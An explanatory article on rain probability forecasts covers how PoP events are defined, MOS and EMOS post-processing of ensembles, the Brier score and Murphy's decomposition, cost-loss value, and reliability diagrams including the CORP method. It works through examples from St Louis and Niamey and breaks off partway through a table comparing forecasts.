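# Calibration of rain probability forecasts and ensemble post-processing with EMOS

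## What a rain probability states and where it comes from

A probability of precipitation (PoP), such as "a 30% chance of rain", is the forecast chance that at least a stated small amount of rain or melted snow will fall at a place within a stated period. Many weather services now derive these probabilities from ensembles, which are sets of weather model runs that differ in their starting conditions or physics. The services then correct the results statistically, because the uncorrected probabilities do not match how often it rains. When probabilities are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the occasions when the forecast is 30%. One standard correction is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which turns the ensemble into a single probability distribution for the rainfall amount.

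### A place, a period and a threshold

A rain probability means nothing until the event behind it is clear. The definition in the US National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean* is the chance that at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) falls at a particular point over a certain period, typically 12 hours. "Tuesday", for instance, runs from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. standard time. If R(s, T) is the amount that falls at place s during period T, and u is the threshold, then

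PoP = P( R(s, T) ≥ u ).

A change in any of s, T or u gives a different event and, usually, a different number.

A rain probability depends on the place it refers to. On one forecast map, for one 12-hour period, the Weather Service's Louisville office gave Bowling Green 20%, Louisville 41% and Lexington 43%. The probability also depends on whether the place is a point or an area. Rain at any point in a city counts as rain in the city, so the chance of rain somewhere in the city is at least as high as the chance at any single point. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, measured the difference with twenty rain gauges around St Louis in the winter of 1972–73. Over 265 twelve-hour periods, a gauge recorded measurable precipitation in 22.7% of periods on average, while at least one of the twenty did so in 33.2%.

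Extending the forecast period cannot lower the probability of rain. If the forecast is 30% for the day and 30% for the night that follows, the chance of rain at some time in the 24 hours is 51% if the two halves are independent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). From these two forecasts alone, it could be anywhere from 30%, if it rains in both halves or in neither, to 60%, if rain in one half rules out rain in the other.

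A higher threshold lowers the probability. A spot with a 60% chance of at least 0.25 mm might have a 10% chance of at least 10 mm. Under the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*, the term assumes a threshold of 0.01 inch, and forecasters who use another should state it. The Met Office in Britain counts from 0.1 mm and Environment Canada from 0.2 mm, so on a drizzly day two national forecasts could give different probabilities for the same weather and both be right.

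Forecasters also confuse these events. In the St Louis experiment, fourteen forecasters issued 771 sets of forecasts, each with probabilities for five single gauges, an average for the whole area, and a probability of rain somewhere in the area. Their point probabilities were well calibrated on average, within 0.002 of the observed frequency, but their probability of rain somewhere in the area averaged 24.0% against an observed 33.2%. On 59 occasions it was lower than one of their point probabilities, which is logically inconsistent. In a questionnaire that Winkler and Murphy gave to almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official definition of PoP, and 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

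The public often misunderstands rain probabilities too. For *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, interviewers asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase meant, and New York was the only city where a majority gave the standard meteorological answer. In Germany, according to Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020), one respondent in five knew that a 30% forecast for Berlin means rain there on 30% of all days with that forecast. Many thought it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. In *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*, the Weather Service scientist Bob Glahn doubts that probability itself is the obstacle, since people deal with chances every day, and suggests that the trouble may lie in how the event is defined. The wrong answers from Germany fit that view fairly well, because these respondents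 understood the percentage as a share but were mistaken about what it was a share of.

### The "confidence times area" formula

Part of the blame belongs to a formula that the Weather Service itself taught. The National Weather Service's *Explaining "Probability of Precipitation"*, a 2008 page from its office near Atlanta, gave as the mathematical definition

PoP = C × A,

where C is the confidence that precipitation will occur somewhere in the forecast area and A is the share of the area that will get measurable precipitation if any occurs. An undated handout, the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, works two cases. A forecaster who is 80% sure of rain that would cover half the area arrives at 40%, and so does one who is 40% sure of rain that would cover all of it.

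The formula is correct, and *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean* (Schaefer and Livingston, 1988) gives the derivation. For N gauges spread over the area, Wᵢ is 1 if gauge i gets measurable rain and 0 if it does not. The point probability at gauge i is the expected value of Wᵢ. The wet fraction of the area is the average of all the Wᵢ, so its expected value is the average of the point probabilities. Because the fraction is zero when no gauge gets wet, its expected value also equals C × A, where C is the chance that at least one gauge gets wet and A is the expected wet fraction when that happens. In the St Louis data, rain fell somewhere in 33.2% of periods, and on average about 68% of the gauges were wet in those periods. The product, 0.332 × 0.68, is close to the 22.7% of periods in which the average gauge recorded rain.

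It still confuses people. The number it yields is an average over the area, and it equals the chance of rain at a reader's own house only if the chance is the same everywhere in the area. People may also take a 40% forecast to mean that 40% of the area will get wet. Schaefer and Livingston accept a version of this, since over a large set of 20% forecasts an average of 20% of the area should get wet. The Weather Service handout says it is wrong for any single afternoon. The two statements are compatible, because the expected coverage can be 40% on a day when everyone gets wet or nobody does. At St Louis, either all twenty gauges or none recorded rain in 77.7% of periods. Forecast wording adds to the confusion. For showers and thunderstorms, the National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Product Specifications Document* (2020) equates "chance", a word about uncertainty, with "scattered", a word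 about coverage, for any PoP from 30% to 50%.

A forecaster can use C × A to get a number for a county, but a reader doesn't need C or A to understand what that number means at a point. Enlarging the forecast area raises C, because rain somewhere in it becomes more likely, and lowers A. If the point probability is uniform, C × A stays the same. The current version of *Explaining "Probability of Precipitation"* omits the formula and keeps only the chance of at least 0.01 inch at the forecast grid point. Forecasters once gave a whole zone one value, but under the National Weather Service's *National Digital Forecast Database and Local Database Description and Specifications* (2023) they fill a grid with 2.5 km spacing over the contiguous United States.

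### From forecasters' judgement to model statistics

The earliest regular PoP forecasts for the American public were local. According to Winkler and Murphy, the Travelers Weather Service began them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and the government's Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. The nationwide programme started in 1965, although the American Meteorological Society's glossary gives 1966, the year the Bureau set up its national programme for verifying the forecasts.

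Forecasters at first set rain probabilities by judgement, and the central guidance sent to local offices was crude. Dallavalle and Dagostaro recount in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* that until April 1969 the guidance for the first forecast period was either 0 or 100%. Statistical methods then took over, and model output statistics (MOS) prevailed. MOS starts from an archive of past model forecasts and the weather that followed. Analysts code each past occasion as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, regress these outcomes on quantities from the model forecasts, and use the fitted value as a probability. Plain linear regression sometimes gives values below 0 or above 1, which analysts reset to 0 or 1.

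MOS replaced an older approach, "perfect prog", in which analysts fitted the regression to observed upper-air conditions and then applied it to model forecasts as though they were observations. Glahn describes two problems with this. The regression did not account for the models' biases, and the rain probabilities varied as much at long lead times as at short ones, although they should have moved closer to the long-run frequency of rain as the model's skill declined. MOS avoids these problems by fitting the regression to the model's own forecasts. Where those forecasts carry little information, the fitted coefficients shrink and the probabilities move towards the long-run frequency. A national MOS product replaced the human-made PoP guidance on 1 January 1972.

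### Ensembles and their errors

MOS in that form used a single model run. An ensemble gives a probability more directly. Forecasters can never know the state of the atmosphere exactly, and small initial errors grow until the forecast is useless. A weather centre therefore runs the model many times from different plausible starting states, sometimes with different model physics too. The spread among these runs, called members, indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

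The simplest probability is then the raw relative frequency, the share of members that predict the event. In an invented example, ten members forecast 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 2, 4 and 11 mm for one place and one 12-hour period. Six of them reach 0.25 mm, so the raw relative frequency is 60% for that threshold, 30% for 1 mm and 10% for 10 mm. Ten members can yield only multiples of 10%, but this is a minor defect compared with the others.

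Model bias is one reason the share of members with rain can be a poor probability. All the members of a single-model ensemble share that model's faults, so counting members doesn't remove those faults. If the model produces drizzle too readily, the members with 0.4 and 0.5 mm may correspond to days that stay dry, and a better estimate would be nearer 40% than 60%.

Ensembles also tend to spread too little. Nobody knows the true distribution of errors in the starting conditions, and Glahn reports that the methods used to generate the different starts produce members that are too similar. All ten members may forecast rain, giving a raw probability of 100%, in situations where it stays dry one time in five. Raw probabilities therefore typically fall near 0 and 100% too often.

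A third error would remain even if a model's physics were perfect. A model computes average rainfall over grid boxes that are kilometres wide, while a gauge collects rain through an opening no larger than a dinner plate. One shower in a corner of the box gives the whole box a little rain but leaves most points in it dry, so the box average tends to exceed small thresholds more often than the gauge does. At large thresholds the gauge tends to exceed them more often, because averaging spreads a local downpour over the whole box. Finer grids reduce this mismatch but don't remove it. The Weather Service's 2023 specification states that the values on its 2.5 km grid are not exact point forecasts.

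Glahn concluded in 2013 that the relative frequencies from ensembles were not reliable and that statistical post-processing was necessary. Post-processing means learning a model's errors from past pairs of forecasts and observations, and using them to correct the next forecast. If rain followed on only 45% of the past occasions when 60% of members were wet, the corrected probability the next time 60% are wet is 45%. MOS does this for a single run. EMOS extends it to ensembles by replacing the count of wet members with one parametric distribution, whose parameters are simple functions of the ensemble, such as its mean. All these methods need past forecasts from the same model covering many kinds of weather because, as Glahn points out, the model's errors cannot be deduced statistically without them. This is why modelling centres rerun new models over past years.

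### Why rainfall is harder to correct than temperature

A simple correction works well for temperature forecasts but not for rainfall forecasts. Temperature errors are roughly bell-shaped and of similar size on warm and cool days, so shifting the forecast to remove bias and widening its spread fixes much of the problem.

At the average St Louis gauge, 77% of the twelve-hour winter periods had no measurable precipitation, so many observations are exactly zero. The distribution of rainfall therefore has a lump of probability at zero and a continuous curve over positive amounts, and a bell curve fitted to it would assign probability to negative rain. Simple corrections to ensemble members also fail at zero. Subtracting 0.5 mm from a dry member gives a negative amount, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it dry, even when the model is known to miss showers.

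Positive rain amounts have a long right tail, because most wet periods bring little rain and a few bring a great deal. In the invented ensemble above, seven of the ten members are below 1 mm, but the mean is 1.9 mm because one member has 11 mm. The mean and the raw probability of heavy rain can therefore depend on a single run. The archive also has the fewest past examples to learn from for the heaviest falls, which matter most for flooding.

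Finally, the uncertainty grows with the amount of rain. When the ensemble mean is 1 mm, the gauge usually collects between zero and a few millimetres. When the mean is 30 mm, a total of 10 or 60 mm is not unusual. A correction with a fixed error width would make the forecast distribution far too wide on nearly dry days and far too narrow in storms, so the width has to increase with the rainfall that the ensemble predicts.

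## Calibration, resolution and sharpness of a yes-or-no forecast

For a yes-or-no event, such as at least 0.25 mm of rain at a gauge in 12 hours, calibration has a short definition. Let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and let p be the forecast probability. The forecasts are calibrated if

P( Y = 1 | p ) = p

for every value of p that the forecaster issues. The match has to hold at 70% as much as at 30%. Meteorologists also call this property reliability. It belongs to a long series of forecasts and outcomes, so nobody can say of a single 30% forecast that it was calibrated.

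Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, work out the relationships between the many definitions of calibration for forecasts in general, and find that most of them coincide when the outcome is yes or no. Marginal calibration remains weaker, because for rain it requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on days when the true chance is 20%, and 20% equally often on days when it is 60%. The average forecast and the overall frequency of rain are both 40%, yet every forecast is wrong. The St Louis forecasters' point probabilities showed this weaker kind of agreement, matching the observed frequency on average.

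*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines forecasts as calibrated on a set of occasions if their probabilities add up to the number of events in that set. The usual definition applies this to each set of occasions with the same forecast. Ten calibrated forecasts of 30% therefore imply about three wet days, but don't identify which days will be wet.

### What calibration leaves out

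If it rains on 28 days out of 100 in some place, a forecaster could issue the base rate, 28%, every day. These forecasts are calibrated, since rain follows 28% of them, but they don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Bröcker points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

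Another forecaster issues 10% before every wet day and 5% before every dry one. A reader who knew this pattern could tell perfectly which days would be wet, but one who took the percentages at face value would leave the umbrella at home on all 28 of them.

The two forecasters differ in resolution, which is how far the observed frequencies differ between occasions that received different forecasts. The constant forecaster has none, and the other has as much as possible. Discrimination, a related property, is how far the forecasts issued before wet days differ from those issued before dry days. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. For rain probabilities it is how close they come to 0 or 100%, and Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, measures it by their variance. A forecaster who issues only 0 or 100% is perfectly sharp, regardless of the outcomes. Accuracy is the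 average closeness of forecasts to outcomes, and skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast.

Real forecasts often rank occasions well but give inaccurate probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts by probability class. From the lowest class (under 20%) to the highest (80% and over), the observed frequencies of rain were 7, 10, 29, 40 and 50%. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but it rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

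### The Brier score and honest forecasting

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was trying to stop forecasters from "playing the system". Under many scoring schemes a forecaster could do better by forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier's remedy was to score probabilities by their squared error. For N forecasts pₜ with outcomes yₜ (1 or 0), the modern form is

B = (1/N) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)².

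The Brier score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for the worst possible. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The score is proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he believes. Suppose he believes the chance of rain is q and issues x. His expected score is

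q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the probability he issues, and the squared term is zero only when x = q. His expected score is therefore lowest only when he issues the probability he believes, which makes the score strictly proper. If he believes the chance of rain is 70%, his expected score is 0.21 if he issues 70% and 0.30 if he issues 100%.

Scoring by absolute error instead of squared error would push honest forecasters into miscalibration. The expected score would be q + x(1 − 2q), a straight line in x, so a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would do best by saying 100%, and one who believed it was 30% would do best by saying 0%.

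The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if something happens that the forecaster had ruled out. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare four sets of solar flare forecasts. One has an infinite mean logarithmic score, although its Brier score (0.184) is better than that of another set (0.193) whose mean logarithmic score is finite. A raw ensemble's mean logarithmic score would also become infinite the first time rain fell when no member had predicted it, so the Brier score is more practical for raw rain probabilities.

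### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score separates into parts for calibration, resolution and the difficulty of forecasting the event. To derive this, suppose the forecaster uses K different probabilities, issuing Pₖ on nₖ occasions, and the event occurs on a fraction fₖ of those occasions. Let ō be the base rate over all N occasions.

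Within group k, the average squared error is (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). This is the formula from the propriety argument, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over the groups gives

B = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The total variance of the outcomes, ō(1 − ō), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups. The right-hand sum is the variance within groups, so it equals ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)². Hence

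B = REL − RES + UNC,

where

- REL (reliability) = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- RES (resolution) = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)²
- UNC (uncertainty) = ō(1 − ō).

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so well-calibrated forecasts have a low value of it. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that all three terms are also Brier scores or differences between them. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the base rate. Reliability is the improvement in score from replacing each Pₖ with fₖ, and resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts improve on the base-rate forecast.

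Consider a record of 100 days. The forecast was 10% on 60 days, of which 6 were wet, 50% on 25 days, of which 10 were wet, and 90% on 15 days, of which 12 were wet. In so short a record chance alone could produce gaps of this size, so assume that a much longer one has the same proportions. The base rate is 28%, and the three terms are:

- UNC = 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016
- REL = 0.60 × 0² + 0.25 × 0.10² + 0.15 × 0.10² = 0.0040
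- RES = 0.60 × 0.18² + 0.25 × 0.12² + 0.15 × 0.52² = 0.0636

The Brier score is 0.0040 − 0.0636 + 0.2016 = 0.1420. If the forecaster had said 40% instead of 50%, and 80% instead of 90%, the reliability term would be zero and the score would be 0.1380. The table compares these forecasts with those of the forecaster who always says 28% and the forecaster who orders the days perfectly.

| Forecasts | REL | RES | Brier score | Skill against base rate | Variance of forecasts |
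|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.0040 | 0.0636 | 0.1420 | 30% | 0.0876 |
| 10%, 40%, 80% | 0 | 0.0636 | 0.1380 | 32% | 0.0636 |
| 5% if dry, 10% if wet | 0.2286 | 0.2016 | 0.2286 | −13% | 0.0005 |

The forecaster with the perfect ordering scores worse than the one who knows nothing about individual days, but would have a score of zero after correcting the two probabilities to 0 and 100%.

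The skill column is the Brier skill score, BSS = 1 − B/B_ref, where B_ref is the score of the reference forecast. With the base rate as reference, it equals (RES − REL)/UNC. The choice of reference can exaggerate a forecast's skill. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one half of the year and on 50% in the other. A constant forecast of 30%, the base rate, scores 0.21. Forecasting 10% in the first half and 50% in the second scores 0.17, a skill of 19%, without using any information about the day's weather. Siegert therefore advises against using the plain average frequency as the reference where the observations have seasons or trends. In his example, seasonal forecasts of European summer temperature improved on the long-run distribution by about 36%, but on a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature by only about 23%, both measured with the CRPS, the counterpart of the Brier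 score for amounts.

The split between reliability and resolution also depends on how the analyst estimates fₖ. Siegert scored 27 forecasts of whether a summer would be warmer than the one before, and their Brier score was 0.139. Replacing five bins with a smooth fitted curve lowered the reliability term from about 0.022 to 0.010 and lowered resolution by about the same amount. If each forecast value occurs only once and has its own fₖ, every fₖ is 0 or 1 and resolution appears perfect.

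### What miscalibration costs a user

Miscalibration can cost a forecast user money even when the reliability term is small. In the standard cost-loss model, protection costs C whether or not it rains, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. If the probability of rain is p, the expected expense is C with protection and pL without, so the user should protect when p is at least C/L. This rule is guaranteed to minimize the expected expense only if the forecast probabilities are calibrated.

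Suppose a builder pays €450 to cover fresh concrete and loses €1,000 if rain falls on it uncovered. The cost-loss ratio C/L is 45%, so the builder covers the concrete whenever the forecast is 50%. Rain follows only 40% of those forecasts, so leaving the concrete uncovered would cost €400 on average. Covering it therefore costs an average of €50 more than necessary on each of the 25 days with a 50% forecast, or €1,250 in all. Over the 100 days, the builder's costs and losses total €24,000, compared with €22,750 with the corrected probabilities.

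Relative economic value puts such totals on a common scale. For frost warnings, *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) sets it to 0 for a user who knows only the base rate and to 1 for a user with perfect forecasts. A builder who knew only the base rate would never cover the concrete and would lose €28,000. With perfect forecasts, the cost would be €12,600. The value is therefore 0.26 for the forecasts as issued and 0.34 after correction.

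Miscalibration leads to the wrong action only for users whose ratio of cost to loss (C/L) lies between a stated probability and the true frequency, here between 40 and 50% or between 80 and 90%. Other users may not notice it. A builder who pays €300 for cover would use it at 40% as well as at 50%. But users who take the right action can still budget wrongly. A builder who pays €600 rightly leaves the concrete uncovered on the 50% days, but expects to lose €12,500 on them and loses €10,000. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) defines the difference between expected and actual cost as the cost gap, and requires both the gap and the actual cost to be small. Both conditions are needed, because the builder who pays €450 has a cost gap of zero but still wastes €1,250.

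Compared with perfect foresight, a user wastes C by protecting on a dry day and L − C by not protecting on a wet one. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, every proper score is a weighted mixture of such losses over all values of C/L, and the Brier score weights these values equally. It is twice the average waste, as a share of L, when users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.1420 means that the average user wastes 7.1% of L per day. Real users are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the loss for each ratio. If one set of forecasts has the lower curve at every ratio, it is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) instead uses the worst case, measuring calibration error by the largest payoff that anyone could lose by trusting the forecasts.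 The worst-placed cost-loss user in the example has a ratio just under 50% and wastes nearly 10% of L on each of the 25 days, about twice as much as the builder.

Forecasts can be calibrated over all days and still mislead a user who cares about only some of them. Suppose rain follows 40% forecasts 55% of the time in summer and 25% of the time in winter, with equally many in each season. The forecasts are calibrated over the year, but a builder who works only in summer and covers concrete when the chance of rain exceeds 45% would leave it uncovered on days when the chance is 55%. Höltgen proves that choosing the action with the best expected result gives the best total result if the forecasts are calibrated on each set of occasions with the same stakes. That condition is stricter than ordinary calibration whenever the stakes vary with the season or the place.

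### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. For a yes-or-no event, Murphy's formula shows why this makes sense. If every Pₖ equals fₖ, the reliability term is zero and the resolution term is simply the variance of the forecasts. The Brier score is then

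B = UNC − Var(p).

Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so the sharpest calibrated forecast always has the best score. The formula does not hold for uncalibrated forecasts. In the table, the 10%, 50% and 90% forecasts have a larger variance than the corrected ones but a worse score, because their extra sharpness comes only from overconfidence.

This aim is still used, for example in *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of calibrated heavy-rain forecasts derived from the ICON-D2-EPS ensemble. The study reports sharpness as the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations. For rain above 5 mm per hour, as lead time increased, this ratio fell from 80% to 60% for the new forecasts and from just under 60% to between 30 and 40% for the raw ones. The comparison probably favours the new product somewhat, since rain over an area is easier to forecast than rain at a single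 grid point. The new product also still over-forecasts when it gives probabilities above 5%, so some of its sharpness may come from miscalibration.

The main objection to the sharpness principle is that no real forecast is perfectly calibrated. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, recounts that the econometrician Alexander Tsyplakov proved the principle for perfectly calibrated forecasts but doubted its practical use for this reason. Requiring perfect calibration would mean accepting the constant 28% forecast and rejecting the 10%, 50% and 90% forecasts, although almost every user who would act differently on the two sets of forecasts is better off with the second. The only exceptions are users with a cost-loss ratio between 80 and 90%, who would protect on the 90% days when they should not. Pohle instead proposes judging calibration and resolution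 jointly, as the Brier score does, because a forecaster may have to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

In one such case, from Brown's data, two forecasters issued probabilities of aircraft icing near several large American cities, some for 12 to 18 hours ahead and some for 1 to 8 hours ahead. The longer-range forecasts were almost free of bias and fairly well calibrated. The short-range ones were too high by 0.11 on average, and when the forecast probability was 50%, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. Yet the short-range forecasts had a skill score of 0.24, against 0.17 for the longer-range ones, because their better resolution outweighed the miscalibration. Ranking strictly by calibration first would have put the longer-range forecasts ahead.

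*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) reports the view, taken by Murphy and Daniel Wilks in 1998, that forecasts have to be calibrated before sharpness matters. This is a sensible order for a published forecast, because the public takes the number at face value and has no archive with which to correct it. For developers, resolution matters more. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always repair reliability, at least in principle, but that matching the probabilities to the observed frequencies cannot improve resolution. A developer choosing between two ensembles should therefore prefer the one with more resolution and recalibrate it, provided that the archive is long enough to estimate the true frequencies and the model's errors stay much the same. Rare events and frequent model upgrades make both conditions hard to meet.

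## Reliability diagrams and the record of published rain forecasts

A reliability diagram plots how often rain followed each forecast probability. It shows at which probabilities the forecasts are too high or too low, whereas the reliability term of the Brier score combines all the calibration errors into one number.

### Drawing and reading the diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst groups past forecasts into bins of the same or similar probability and calculates the share of forecasts in each bin that were followed by rain. Each bin becomes a point, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The 100-day record in the previous section has three forecast values, so its diagram has three points: (10%, 10%), (50%, 40%) and (90%,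 80%).

A point below the diagonal means that it rained less often than forecast, which meteorologists call overforecasting. A point above it means underforecasting. If the points rise less steeply than the diagonal, the low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high, so the forecaster is overconfident. Brier's 85 forecasts from 1950 showed both overforecasting and overconfidence. With each class placed at its midpoint, all five points lie below the diagonal and rise about half as steeply as it does. Wilks explains in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts* that, for an ensemble, a slope that is too flat is a sign of members that are too alike. A slope steeper than the diagonal indicates underconfidence and, for an ensemble, too much spread.

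A complete diagram also includes a histogram of how often the forecaster used each probability. The histogram shows sharpness, which the points alone do not, since two forecasters can both have every point on the diagonal even if one of them forecasts 30% nine days out of ten. It also shows how many forecasts each point is based on, and so which points can be trusted.

Some reliability diagrams, called attributes diagrams, add a horizontal line at the base rate and a "no skill" line halfway between it and the diagonal. The halfway line follows from Murphy's decomposition, which shows that the forecasts in a bin improve on the base-rate forecast only if the observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate.

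### How far chance moves a point

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts give points off the diagonal, because the number of wet days varies by chance. If n forecasts of probability p are calibrated and the occasions are independent, the observed frequency has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For 20 forecasts of 30%, the standard error is √(0.21/20), or about 0.10, so anywhere from two to ten wet days (10 to 50%) would be compatible with calibration. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts. In the 100-day record, the 25 forecasts of 50% also have a standard error of 0.10. The observed 40% is only one standard error below the forecast, so it is also compatible with calibration.

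Analysts draw two kinds of bars for this error. Consistency bars surround the diagonal and cover the frequencies that calibrated forecasts would usually produce, so a point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration. Confidence bars surround the observed point and cover the plausible values of the true frequency. The formula above approximates both, but it works poorly for small bins and for probabilities near 0 or 100%. Resampling is the alternative. For consistency bars, a computer simulates an outcome for every past forecast, using the forecast as the chance of rain, and recalculates the frequency of rain in each bin. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the results for each bin form its bar. Even if the forecasts are calibrated, about one point in ten will fall outside its bar.

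Both methods treat the occasions as independent, but wet days come in spells, and neighbouring gauges tend to be wet or dry together, as at St Louis. If stations came in groups of ten that always had the same forecast and the same outcome, 10,000 forecasts would hold only as much information as 1,000, and the bars should be about three times as wide as the formula makes them.

### The choice of bins

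Binning is simple when a forecaster uses only a few probabilities, because each value can be its own bin. In the St Louis experiment described by Murphy and Winkler (1973) in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, forecasters had to choose from thirteen values: 0, 2 and 5%, and the multiples of ten from 10 to 100%. A statistical method such as EMOS can produce any probability, so the analyst has to decide where one bin ends and the next begins.

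The choice of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, took EMOS forecasts of daily rain at Niamey, Niger, for 92 days between July and September 2016. They drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different curves. The one with 10 bins had a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 25%. With 10 bins, the average bin holds about nine days, so one wet day more or less moves its point by about 11 percentage points, and a small shift in the edges can move several days from one bin to another.

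Dimitriadis and colleagues found that bins remain unstable even when they hold equal numbers of forecasts, typically because the same forecast value occurs many times at the edge of a bin. The position of the point within its bin also matters. If most forecasts in a bin from 0 to 10% are 1%, a point plotted at the midpoint of 5% will look like overforecasting even if the forecasts are perfect. Plotting the point at the bin's average forecast is better.

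Any measure of miscalibration based on the bins is unstable for the same reasons, sometimes even in large data sets. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) quote a warning by Arrieta-Ibarra and co-authors that arbitrary bins let an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or not.

### The CORP method

The alternative that Dimitriadis and colleagues propose, CORP, takes the choice away from the analyst. The letters stand for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. The method makes one assumption, that the true chance of rain never falls as the forecast rises. Statisticians call fitting a curve under that constraint isotonic regression, and the PAV algorithm does it as follows:

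1. Put the forecasts in increasing order, each with its outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Treat identical forecasts as one block and use their average outcome.
2. Find a block whose value is higher than that of the next block. Merge the two and give the merged block the average of all its outcomes.
3. Repeat until the values never decrease.

For example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The only violation is between the second and third, because it rained after the forecast of 0.2 but not after the forecast of 0.3. Merging them gives both a value of 0.5, so the sequence becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. One merger can cause another. If the fourth day had also been dry, the merged value of 0.5 would exceed the 0 after it, and the second, third and fourth days would all get 1/3.

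The CORP diagram plots these recalibrated values against the original forecasts and joins them with straight lines. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the observed frequency of rain in that bin. The data determine the number and position of the bins, so any two analysts with the same data get the same diagram. No other recalibration that keeps the order of the forecasts has a better Brier score, or any other better proper score, on the same data.

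The recalibrated values also replace the observed frequencies in the Brier decomposition. In the example, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.083, and the miscalibration term is this difference, 0.133. The discrimination term, the counterpart of resolution, is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate's score, 0.222 − 0.083 = 0.139. If the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, the two terms equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

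Six days are far too few to conclude that a 40% forecast means certain rain, and CORP does not remove this problem. Its miscalibration term is never negative and is zero only if the forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly. A calibrated forecaster will therefore almost always appear slightly miscalibrated, and more so in a short record. The CORP curve needs uncertainty bars as much as binned points do. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute them by resampling, or from large-sample theory when the archive is long. Their bars also assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order does not matter.

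In simulations, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than binned curves were at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat. In that case, using very few bins did slightly better, but it did badly in almost all other cases. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as many forecasts if every forecast value is different, compared with four times as many if the forecaster uses only a few values.

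Assuming that the curve rises can also hide a real fault. If it truly rains more often after 70% forecasts than after 80% forecasts, the algorithm merges the two and draws a flat line. Forecasts from The Weather Channel, described below, had this fault.

### Four forecasts for Niamey

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied CORP to four sets of forecasts for the same 92 days. ENS is the uncorrected fraction of members predicting rain in the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and EMOS is the corrected version of ENS. EPC ("extended probabilistic climatology") is a reference forecast, and the logistic forecast comes from a purely data-driven statistical model.

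| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 | 16% |
| EMOS | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 | 5% |
| EPC | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 | 4% |
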